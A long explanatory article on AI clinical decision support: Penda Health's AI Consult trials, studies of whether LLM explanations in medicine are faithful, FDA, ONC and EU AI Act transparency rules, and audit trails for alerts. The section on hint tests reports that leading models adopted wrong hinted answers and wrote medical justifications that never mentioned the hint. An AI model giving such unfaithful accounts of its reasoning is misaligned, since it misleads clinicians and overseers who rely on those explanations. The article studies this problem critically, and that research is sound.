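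*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that replaced it in January 2025. It runs in the background whenever a clinician finishes typing in one of five key parts of the record and moves on. These parts cover the main complaint and vital signs, the clinical notes, the tests ordered, the diagnosis, and the treatment. The software sends the model what the clinician has recorded so far, with separate instructions for each part, and the reply takes less than three seconds on average. Penda had first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

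Each reply has a colour, a reason and a recommended action:

| Colour | What the clinician sees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Green (no concerns) | A tick | Throat infection with a positive strep test: the diagnosis fits |
| Yellow (moderate concern) | A ringing bell, which she may open or ignore | Baby with loose stools: the note omits how often and how much |
| Red (serious concern) | A pop-up, which she must view and acknowledge before continuing | Toddler with diarrhoea: the antibiotic metronidazole is unnecessary |

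After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can still keep her decision. If she changes it, the tool checks again and may return a different colour. Penda adjusted how often each colour appeared by rewriting the model's instructions. In early tests, too many red alerts concerned gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those gaps but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.

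### Better notes, but no clear benefit to patients

The randomised trial ran in 16 clinics from April to July 2025. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. A panel of Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, decided whether each patient's treatment had failed. Failure included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription.

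Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another had 90 and 585. If failures were more common in the clinics that contributed most to the group with the tool, the raw figures would make the tool look worse than it was.

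The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so its result makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls the tool safe. Reviewers attributed none of the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to the tool, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

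The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be the model's text rather than a change in what the clinician thought or did. The trial found no clear difference in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, though that comparison included few patients.

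The most useful evidence on the quality of the alerts is the panel's review of 1,000 red ones. The panel rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases and mostly so in another 424. It considered 42 alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Only 232 clinicians ignored the advice, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed at least part of it. The panel presumably faulted many of them for adopting only some of a good recommendation. Advice often has several parts, such as stopping one drug, starting another and repeating a measurement, and the published figures don't show which parts clinicians left out. The review also didn't report whether the facts given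 as the reason for each alert matched the patient record.

### Fewer errors after an active rollout

Korom and colleagues' earlier study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the software ran the same checks but stored the results without showing them, so the researchers could count the alerts these clinicians would have received. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

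The main comparison began in March, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool:

| Type of error | Relative reduction with the tool | One fewer error for every |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 31.8% | 11 visits |
| Tests | 10.3% | 28 visits |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 18 visits |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 14 visits |

These figures imply that the physician reviewers found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. The improvement is worthwhile, but the reviewers still found fault with about half of the treatment plans. They often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), and they could judge only what clinicians had written. If a clinician had always asked about allergies but started recording the answers only after an alert prompted her to, her measured error rate would fall without any change in care.

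Patients reported similar results in both groups. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 38% of patients answered the follow-up call.

At first, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved. Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last response at any stage was red. The rate started at 35% to 40% both for clinicians with the tool and for those without it, so seeing the alerts had made little difference. Penda then began an active rollout. Colleagues at each clinic coached clinicians in using the tool, and managers showed each clinician how her own rate compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Penda had also made the tool faster and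 more reliable by then, which may explain part of the drop.

A lower rate isn't always better, because some red alerts are wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything. Under pressure to improve her figures, she might switch to tablets that the patient can't keep down. The later trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so it may better show what clinicians do when they aren't ranked.

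The colours gave some indication of whether a diagnosis was wrong. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits where the last response on the diagnosis was red, 35.3% where it was yellow, and 20.5% where it was green. For tests, the error rate was similar for all three colours, at 29.4% for red, 32.5% for yellow and 30.7% for green.

Checking and responding to alerts may also take time. The typical visit in the 2025 study lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, and the gap was widest in visits where the tool ran many times. In the later trial, the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

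OpenAI funded the 2025 study, helped analyse and report it, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI. OpenAI says that Penda built the tool and that its own role was as a research partner. Hiding from the raters which group each visit belonged to protects against some kinds of bias, but independent results are still more convincing. None of the 2026 trial's authors lists an OpenAI affiliation, though three of them also worked on the 2025 study.

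### Checking an alert about something missing

Suppose a four-year-old has a cough and difficulty breathing, and the clinician moves on without entering a breathing rate. A sample alert in AI Consult's instructions covers this case. It is red, gives the missing rate as its reason, and includes directions to record the rate and look for signs of distress. The clinician can confirm the reason by looking at one field on the screen, then count the child's breaths.

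This is much easier than checking the apixaban flag, where a gap in the record cast doubt on a fact about the patient. Here the gap itself is the problem, so the clinician can confirm it from the record alone. The tool can still misread a long note and report that something is missing when it is there, but she has just written the note and can usually find the line.

Alerts about a patient's history are nearly as easy to check. In the yellow example in the table, the tool flagged that the note on a ten-month-old didn't give the frequency or amount of loose stools, which help to show whether a child risks dehydration. The clinician added that the child passed a small amount every four to six hours. Such alerts are easy to resolve, which may partly explain why errors in history and examination fell more than any other kind. But a clinician can also clear an alert just by typing. If the tool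 flags that nobody has checked a feverish child for a stiff neck, a hurried clinician could enter "neck soft" without touching the child, and the model couldn't detect it.

Even when an alert is about a missing measurement, the clinician may not be able to find out why it is red. The published instructions classify a breathing complaint without a breathing rate as yellow in one place and red in another, so she can verify that the rate is missing but can't tell from the instructions how serious the alert should be.

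### Checking an objection to a diagnosis or treatment

Objections to a diagnosis are harder to check because they combine facts about the patient with medical judgement. In one visit, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old. A red alert showed that the child's haemoglobin (9.90 g/dL) and average red blood cell size (58.30 fL) were both low, and that the diagnosis did not mention anaemia. The clinician could check both numbers against the laboratory result in seconds.

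The alert recommended looking for the cause, perhaps with iron tests. The clinician instead added "iron deficiency anemia" to the diagnosis, and the final record shows no iron test. The child's results confirmed anaemia but did not establish its cause. Iron deficiency is a common cause of small red cells, but inherited blood disorders can cause them too.

Checking the alert's objection to metronidazole also requires outside knowledge. According to the alert, the drug was unnecessary because nobody had found a protozoal infection (one caused by a single-celled parasite). The clinician could confirm that the stool test showed no parasites, but she would need a guideline to check that this justified withholding the drug, and the alert didn't quote one. She removed the prescription, which was probably right, but the record can't show whether she knew the guidance or trusted the tool.

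Local knowledge can make a wrong objection easy to spot. AI Consult's instructions include a note that Zefcolin, a brand sold in Kenya, is a cough syrup and not a cephalosporin antibiotic, presumably because the model had confused the two. A Kenyan clinician would notice that mistake at once but might miss a subtle error about when to treat a fever.

### Why a written reason can omit the real cause

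An LLM produces text in small pieces, each of which depends on all the text before it. For AI Consult, that text includes the patient's details, Penda's instructions and several sample alerts. The published instructions make the model write the colour before the reason, so the colour is fixed before the explanation starts. The model then generates a reason that fits the colour and the note, but nothing forces it to mention whatever made red more likely than yellow.

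For example, the instructions include a sample red alert about a four-year-old with a high fever and a severe headache. If a similar child came in, the resemblance alone might turn the alert red. The model might then cite a missing neck examination, as the sample does, even if the alert would still have been red after a complete examination.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is known as chain of thought. The text can then affect the answer, but it may still leave out something important. Researchers often test for this by planting a hint:

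1. They ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, adding a hint such as "The correct answer is option B."
3. They check whether the answer changes to B.
4. If it does, they check whether the model's explanation mentions the hint.

When the answer changes to match the hint in most cases, the hint must have had an effect, so an explanation that leaves out the hint is incomplete, even if it sounds sensible.

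### Medical results from hint tests

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three leading models of 2025 the same 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. With hints that pointed to a wrong option, the results were:

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
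| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost never |

A physician reading most of these explanations would have seen a medical argument for the wrong answer and no sign that someone had suggested it. Claude's greater openness didn't make it more accurate. An earlier benchmark, MedOmni-45° (2025), included seven kinds of hint on medical questions. According to Afolabi and colleagues, no model tested on it combined good performance with safe handling of the hints.

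The hint in the 2026 study was blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably treat it as an instruction. The researchers also counted mentions of the hint by searching for set phrases, which could miss subtle acknowledgements. The search could also overcount acknowledgements, because a model may mention a hint without admitting that it relied on the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a stricter standard, in which LLM judges accept an explanation as faithful only if it presents the hint as a reason for the answer.

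Nobody has published a hint test of AI Consult, but the model reads the clinician's diagnosis before reviewing it, which is similar to being given a hint. If that diagnosis influences the model as strongly as an exam hint, the tool may approve some wrong diagnoses because the clinician proposed them. The clinician would probably see a green tick and an explanation that the diagnosis fits the symptoms, with no mention of that influence. Penda could test this by entering different diagnoses for the same patient and comparing the colours.

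Outside medicine, researchers disagree about what an unmentioned hint proves. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint might produce one obviously illogical step or slightly bias many steps, so that no single sentence reveals it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can reflect a hint without naming it. In one of its examples, the model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear, which helped it reach the hinted answer. The written argument may well have contributed to that answer, but a reader would still not know why the model had reinterpreted the phrase so oddly.

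### What happens when researchers delete the stated reasons

Researchers also test explanations by removing a fact that the model gave as a reason and asking the question again. When Afolabi and colleagues did this, only about 10% of the deletions changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 medical exam questions and found that removing a cited concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases. They recommend treating a model's explanation as a hypothesis about its reasoning.

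That advice is sensible, but the percentages are weaker evidence than the hint tests. Suppose a doctor diagnoses pneumonia from a fever, a cough, crackling sounds in the lungs and a cloudy X-ray. She would make the same diagnosis without the cough, even though it was one of her reasons. Any explanation that lists more clues than the conclusion needs will do badly on a test that removes them one at a time.

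This may also account for Bolla and colleagues' most surprising result. Deleting a cited concept changed the answer less often when the model had been right (21.2%) than when it had been wrong (39.8%). They see this as a sign that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But easy questions tend to contain more clues, so models would get them right more often and depend less on any one clue.

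It is also unclear what the researchers deleted in their worked example, which describes a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. The model cites five concepts, three of which count as real causes of its answer. Two of those three, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", are the model's own conclusions and don't appear in the case description as printed.

When a clinician seeks a second opinion from another AI, the two models may agree on a diagnosis without having reached it from the same evidence. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average only 8.8% of the concepts they cited were the same, though different wording may explain part of the gap. The clinician would have to compare the models' reasons to find out whether they used the same evidence.

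### Using a reason that may not be faithful

As Fok and Weld argue, a reason that a clinician can check is useful even if it doesn't reflect what caused the model's output. For example, the anaemic child's haemoglobin was 9.90 whether the model reacted to that number or to a resemblance between the note and a sample in its instructions. The argument works well for reasons that consist of values, dates and blank fields.

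An alert can also help by prompting the clinician to re-examine the patient. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a possible heart defect in a baby. She listened to the baby's chest and heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed the defect.

The individual facts in an LLM's answer may also be more reliable than its account of its own reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues asked five physicians to judge answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to 30 questions that patients had posted online. The physicians flagged invented facts in 0.7% of their ratings of Claude and in none of their ratings of the other two. But they had no patient records to check the answers against, and an alert depends on details from the record.

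As with quotations from guidelines, accurate details can mislead if the model leaves out others. Suppose an alert flags an antibiotic as inappropriate because a child's temperature is normal and her chest is clear. Both could be correct, but the note might also record that her mother gave her paracetamol an hour earlier, which can bring down a fever. A clinician would find this only by rereading the note, which takes longer than checking the facts in the alert.

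For blank fields, Penda could avoid the problem by using ordinary rules. Software can detect a missing breathing rate without an LLM and report exactly what triggered the alert. Penda's earlier rule-based reminders and other efforts to improve care helped raise guideline adherence from 40% to over 90% within a year, but the reminders covered only some common conditions. An LLM could identify from the free text whether the child has a breathing problem, and a rule could then check whether the breathing rate is blank. The alert could show both steps: "Breathing complaint found in note: 'cough and difficult breathing'. Breathing rate: blank."

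## What the law requires clinicians to be shown

Penda chose what AI Consult would display to its clinicians. Developers in the United States and the European Union must also consider the law, though its requirements are limited. US law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations, but it doesn't require every developer to make that possible. A separate US rule makes developers disclose general facts about predictive models, but the government is withdrawing it on 28 December 2026. The EU's AI Act imposes broader duties, most of which will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

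### Four conditions for avoiding device regulation

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the US, including some software. In 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took certain decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets this exemption. To qualify, software has to meet all four conditions:

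1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the developer does not intend her to rely primarily on the software.

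Medical information can be hard to distinguish from a signal or pattern, and the FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. A potassium result in the patient record is medical information, but software that calculates the potassium level from a laboratory instrument's raw signal is a device. A single blood glucose result is also medical information, whereas a stream of readings from a glucose sensor is a pattern.

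The software's recommendations may inform a clinician's judgement but not replace or direct it. A list of suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs can meet this condition. If only one option is clinically appropriate, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that one, provided it meets the other conditions. This policy may also cover software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems, but not software that makes urgent predictions, such as whether a patient will have a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

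Software that fails a condition for the exemption is regulated as a device and may need the FDA's clearance or approval before sale. A developer that can't explain its software's recommendations, or doesn't want to, can therefore sell it as a regulated device, which doesn't have to meet the independent review condition.

### What the FDA recommends showing

The guidance recommends four kinds of information for meeting the review condition. The right-hand column applies them to the earlier example of a rule that warns about low potassium when a doctor orders digoxin:

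| Recommended information | Digoxin example |
|---|---|
| Purpose, intended users and intended patients | For hospital doctors prescribing digoxin to adults |
| Data the software needs, how to obtain them, and the quality required | Latest potassium result, no more than seven days old, from an undamaged blood sample |
| How developers built and tested the software, in plain language | The rule, the dated drug reference behind it, and any study of how well it works |
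| Relevant facts about this patient, including what is unknown | "Potassium 4.2 mmol/L, 4 March, 10 days old. Current level unknown." |

The information in the first three rows is the same for every patient, and the developer can put it in the product's labelling. Only the last row contains evidence about the patient, and the FDA recommends including it in the software's output. The FDA's examples of unknowns are missing, corrupted and unexpected input values. In the digoxin case, the potassium result might be missing, corrupted in transmission from the laboratory, or an implausible 56.6.

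This recommendation would improve a vague alert, but it may not help when no alert appears. The badly written digoxin rule described earlier displays nothing if the patient has no potassium result. The review condition concerns the basis for recommendations that software presents, and in that case the rule presents none. A developer could meet the condition for every alert and still leave the doctor unaware that the software had no potassium result to check.

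For a machine-learned model, the FDA recommends describing the data so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their own patients. Developers should also give the results of validation studies and identify groups in which performance is untested or varies widely. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, and whether or not it is proprietary. The FDA also warns against overloading clinicians, and suggests showing the information most relevant to the decision first, with more detail available on request.

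In one of the FDA's examples, software uses a woman's record and latest mammogram report to list options for follow-up. The decision isn't urgent, and the labelling gives the software's purpose, its intended users and the size of its training data, 100,000 cases from ten sites. The FDA still considers the software a device because the disclosure is incomplete. The software doesn't adequately disclose which items it took from the record or the report, and it doesn't identify the main variables behind its recommendations. The developer also leaves out details such as the mix of ethnic groups and breast densities in the data.

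A developer might try to fix part of this by adding a feature attribution list. The guidance does not specify how to identify the main variables or how to test whether the list is faithful. As the sepsis examples showed, the order of such a list can depend on the method and the baseline. A clinician would probably learn more from seeing how her patient's data match a guideline's criteria, which the FDA also suggests showing, because she can check each match against the record.

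FDA guidance does not bind developers. The word "should" in it marks a recommendation, and developers may meet the review condition in another way.

### A drug alert, a sepsis alert and an X-ray flag

The FDA lists drug-interaction alerts among its examples of software that can qualify for the exemption, as long as they draw on current, reliable sources and meet the review condition. Its examples also include software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin. But software is a device if it uses a patient's symptoms, diagnosis and digoxin level to detect likely poisoning and then indicates the antidote, because it directs a specific treatment and the decision is urgent.

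A sepsis alert is a device for similar reasons. According to the guidance, if software analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition and raise an alarm, it gives a specific diagnostic output or directive and supports a time-critical decision. The FDA holds that time-critical software cannot meet the review condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. By the FDA's reasoning, even a perfect version of the list in TREWS would not make such an alert exempt.

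Software that warns of general deterioration from hourly heart rate and oxygen readings fails all four conditions because the FDA treats such a series as a pattern. The guidance doesn't name commercial products, but the deterioration score used in New Jersey, which its software recalculates every 15 minutes, seems to raise the same questions.

Urgency is a poor guide to how long a particular check takes, although the FDA is right that it makes review harder. A nurse can quickly add up a simple early warning score for a patient who is getting worse, while a busy doctor may have no time to read a reference entry about a routine prescription. The FDA's position does focus its oversight on alerts where a mistake could quickly cause harm, but it also means that a developer cannot gain an exemption by making a sepsis alert much easier to check.

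The X-ray flag fails the first condition because the software analyses a medical image. Adding a heatmap, a box around the finding or a card telling the doctor where to look does not change its legal status. Software that works from the radiologist's written report may qualify. Legal status has little to do with how easily a clinician can check the result. A doctor can compare a box around a suspected broken rib with the image in seconds, but the software that drew the box is still a device. In another of the FDA's examples, software ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It could be exempt if it supplied the full study reports and identified the studies that best matched the patient, though few doctors would have time to read the reports.

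The apixaban flag is harder to classify. The guidance mentions discharge papers among the patient summaries that exempt software may produce, but a program that checks a summary may not be recommending any treatment. If the review condition did apply, "No supporting evidence found" would be a poor way to meet it unless the flag also showed what the software had searched.

### Whether clinicians actually review the evidence

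The statute concerns what the software is intended to enable clinicians to do, so a developer could satisfy it by providing a link to the information needed for a review, even if nobody opens it. The students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment had such a link, but they often followed false alerts anyway.

Requiring access to the evidence is a sensible start, because people can't review evidence they never receive and a regulator can't watch every clinician. The FDA goes slightly further, noting that in some cases developers may need usability testing to evaluate whether their software meets the review condition. In such a test, researchers observe typical users trying the product on realistic tasks.

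This is only a partial answer, because the guidance doesn't specify which products need testing, how many clinicians should take part, or what result is good enough. A developer could watch ten doctors find the evidence panel when asked and still not know whether they would open it during a shift or notice a mistake in it.

A more demanding test would include wrong recommendations and count how many the clinicians rejected. Suppose 20 clinicians each see two wrong recommendations and together reject 24 of the 40. The rejection rate is 60%, but with so few decisions, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The developer would also need a comparison group working without the software. Such a test takes more effort than checking that a button works, but it would address the objection directly.

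### HTI-1 and the 31 source attributes

US hospitals have also received information about predictive software through a separate programme that certifies patient record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, sets the standards. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

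In its 2024 HTI-1 rule, ONC added requirements for "predictive decision support interventions". ONC's *DSI Criterion Resource Guide* (2024) defines these as technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that "derive relationships from training or example data". The definition covers a sepsis score trained on patient data but not a digoxin rule that a pharmacist wrote by hand.

Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers such a tool have had to give users 31 facts about it, called source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, its validation and performance, and the plans for maintaining and monitoring it. People often call the document listing these attributes a model card, and the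 California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares it to a nutrition label. Developers also had to apply risk management to these tools.

A model card describes the model in general and contains no evidence about an individual patient. Suppose a sepsis model's card reports that 14% of its alerts are correct at a certain threshold. A nurse who gets an alert can take 14% as a rough starting estimate of the chance that her patient has sepsis, if her ward's patients resemble those in the validation study. To improve on that estimate, she needs to examine the patient and see the patient's lactate, blood pressure and temperature, with the time of each measurement. She can't learn from the card that the lactate result belongs to someone else, or from the measurements, even if they are all correct, that the model performs badly in patients with cancer.

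The card may not describe the version running in a particular hospital. Epic's second sepsis model, for instance, trains on each hospital's own patients, so results from elsewhere may not apply. HTI-1 partly allowed for this by requiring certified software to let users write or revise source attributes. A hospital could therefore add its own test results, but it would have to vouch for them, because developers are not responsible for the accuracy of information that users have changed (ONC, 2024).

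According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), HTI-1's disclosure duty applies only to predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified software. A hospital that buys a separate model from another company might still have to ask that company for the same details.

### HTI-5 removes the model cards

ONC released its HTI-5 final rule on 26 October 2026. It had proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revising seven, but the final rule removes 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC went ahead with its proposal to remove the model cards.

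Nonalgorithmic gives three reasons from the final rule: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* notes that the earlier proposal also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The final rule itself, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues more generally that fewer requirements will bring more competitors into the market and give developers more time to work on what hospitals and doctors need.

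The government estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, counting savings indefinitely into the future. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) puts the annual saving at $108.1 million from 2027, discounted at 7% a year. Dividing $108.1 million by 0.07 gives about $1.54 billion, the present value of that saving continued for ever. The total therefore can't show whether the model cards cost more than they were worth.

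A large majority of public comments on the model cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some pointed out that the cards were mainly for hospital staff who choose software, oversee it and investigate safety problems, rather than for bedside clinicians. Software developers were happier with the rule as a whole. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of patient record software, welcomed several of the changes, though its statement doesn't mention model cards.

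ONC's point about bedside use is plausible, and the interviews with TREWS users support it. But somebody at the hospital should see good evidence of a model's accuracy before the hospital adopts it. Many hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without such evidence. A nurse in the middle of a shift can't do much with validation results, but a purchasing committee can ask whether they came from patients like the hospital's own.

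The argument that safety is the FDA's responsibility is stronger for sepsis alarms than for software that qualifies for the exemption. The FDA's guidance treats sepsis alarms as devices, so its oversight should cover them. For exempt software, Nonalgorithmic concludes that the discrimination rule is now the only federal minimum. This slightly overstates the gap, since developers must still meet the review condition to qualify, and the FDA's recommendations for meeting it overlap with the model cards. But those recommendations aren't binding, and developers don't have to submit exempt software to the FDA before selling it. Hospitals are losing a standard list that they could expect from every certified supplier.

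The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and a few of its provisions follow on 1 January 2027, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic lists the paragraphs on source attributes and risk management among those removed, but not the opening requirements in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024). Under these, software must present its advice while the user is working in it, let selected staff configure that advice by user role, and be able to act on medications, allergies and problems imported from another provider's summary. None of these requirements makes the software show why an alert appeared.

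Developers can keep producing model cards voluntarily, and hospitals can demand them. Nonalgorithmic recommends writing the 31 attributes into purchase contracts and asking for them again with every model update. A large hospital group may have enough bargaining power to insist on this, but a small rural hospital may not.

A recent Medicare pilot suggests that the information about funding matters. AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, and the companies that supply it earn part of their pay from savings on denials. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that human review raised the figure to 84%. People therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. This doesn't prove that the payments influenced the software, but anyone assessing it would want to know about them.

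### Duties under the EU's AI Act

European device law has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review. An independent body must assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it can be sold. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classifies such software as high-risk if it uses AI. A learned sepsis score or an X-ray model would normally be high-risk. A simple digoxin rule probably falls outside the Act, whose definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people.

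The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give clear instructions to the organisations that use them. These cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and limits, the data it needs and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of patients. Much of this resembles an American model card. The system must also be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A hospital could therefore receive accuracy figures for a sepsis model that shows nurses a score without the patient measurements behind it.

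The provisions on human oversight apply more directly to individual alerts. Developers have to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Hospitals have to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act also requires developers to enable these people to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since a warning did not protect the students in the prescribing experiment. Like the American review condition, these provisions make checking possible but do not establish that it happens.

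High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, for purposes that include identifying risks and monitoring the system after sale. Developers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. For medical software, the Act does not list in detail what each entry must contain, so a log could comply without preserving the exact screen a doctor saw.

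The Act gives the right to an explanation to the person affected by a decision, not to the clinician. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision then has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to systems on a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes software for prioritising emergency patients but not medical devices in general. This provision may therefore entitle a patient to an explanation if an emergency triage system puts them at the back of the queue, but it does not if an X-ray model misses their cancer.

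The original Act would have applied the high-risk duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone that date to 2 August 2028 and to apply the duties for the separately listed uses from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would no longer apply to them directly. A European hospital that wants accuracy figures and usable logs from software it buys now should therefore ask for them in the contract, as American hospitals will have to do for model cards.

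## Reconstructing an alert after the event

Clinicians often respond to an alert in seconds, but investigators examine the decision weeks or months later, using a patient record that has since changed. An audit trail is a record that lets others work out what the software did and what the clinician saw and did. If it contains too little, investigators can reach the wrong conclusion without realising it.

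### The 02:10 alert

In an invented case, a 68-year-old man is recovering from bowel surgery. Two nights after the operation, at 02:10, a sepsis alert with a score of 64 appears on the night doctor's screen. Below the score is a sentence that an LLM has written from his notes: "Fever and fast breathing after bowel surgery; surgeon saw no sign of a leak at 18:20." The doctor dismisses the alert a minute later. By 06:30 the man is in intensive care with septic shock from a leak in his bowel. Six weeks later, reviewers ask what the doctor could have known, and find this in his record:

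| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 00:55 | Lactate 4.1 mmol/L |
| 01:50 | Blood pressure 88/52 |
| 02:10 | Sepsis alert, score 64 |
| 02:11 | Alert dismissed |

The high lactate and dangerously low blood pressure that the doctor seems to have ignored were not in the record at 02:10. The laboratory had mixed up two samples and first reported the patient's lactate as 1.9, which is normal. It corrected the result at 03:25, and the record lists the new value under the time the nurse took the blood. The nurse measured the low blood pressure at 01:50 but had to help another patient and didn't enter it until 02:30. At 02:10, the latest blood pressure on the screen was 118/70, from 22:00.

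This doesn't completely clear the doctor. The alert also showed a temperature of 38.4°C and a breathing rate of 26, which are good reasons to examine a man who has just had bowel surgery. If the screen gave the time of the blood pressure reading, she could have noticed that it was four hours old. But the reviewers would now do better to ask why nobody told her about the corrected lactate at 03:25, three hours before he reached intensive care.

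### What the audit trail should contain

The reviewers could learn all this only if the software had saved the details at the time. For this alert, a sufficient entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input values as they stood | Lactate 1.9, blood pressure 118/70, breathing rate 26, temperature 38.4 |
| Time measured and time received | Lactate: 00:55, received 01:35. Blood pressure: 22:00, received 22:04 |
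| Missing values | Urine output missing; model used the ward average |
| Versions | Sepsis model 3.1; alert rules of 12 January; language model and its instructions |
| Score and threshold | 64; alerts start at 60 |
| Retrieved passages | Surgeon's note, 18:20, and nurse's note, 23:15, both in full |
| Exact screen | Picture of the alert, including the LLM's sentence |
| Evidence opened | Lactate result, for six seconds; surgeon's note not opened |
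| Response and reason | Dismissed 02:11, "Already reviewed" |

The entry for each alert should record when each value was measured and when it arrived, because a measurement can't influence a decision before it arrives. The entry should also include a picture of the screen, because the same alert may show three reasons on a desktop computer and one on a phone. If the alert listed feature attributions, the entry should include the attribution method and the baseline, since either can change the order of the list.

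The software should also keep a shorter entry when it runs a score calculation but shows no alert. Otherwise, reviewers can't tell whether the score was low, a suppression rule blocked the alert for a high score, or the calculation failed because a result was missing.

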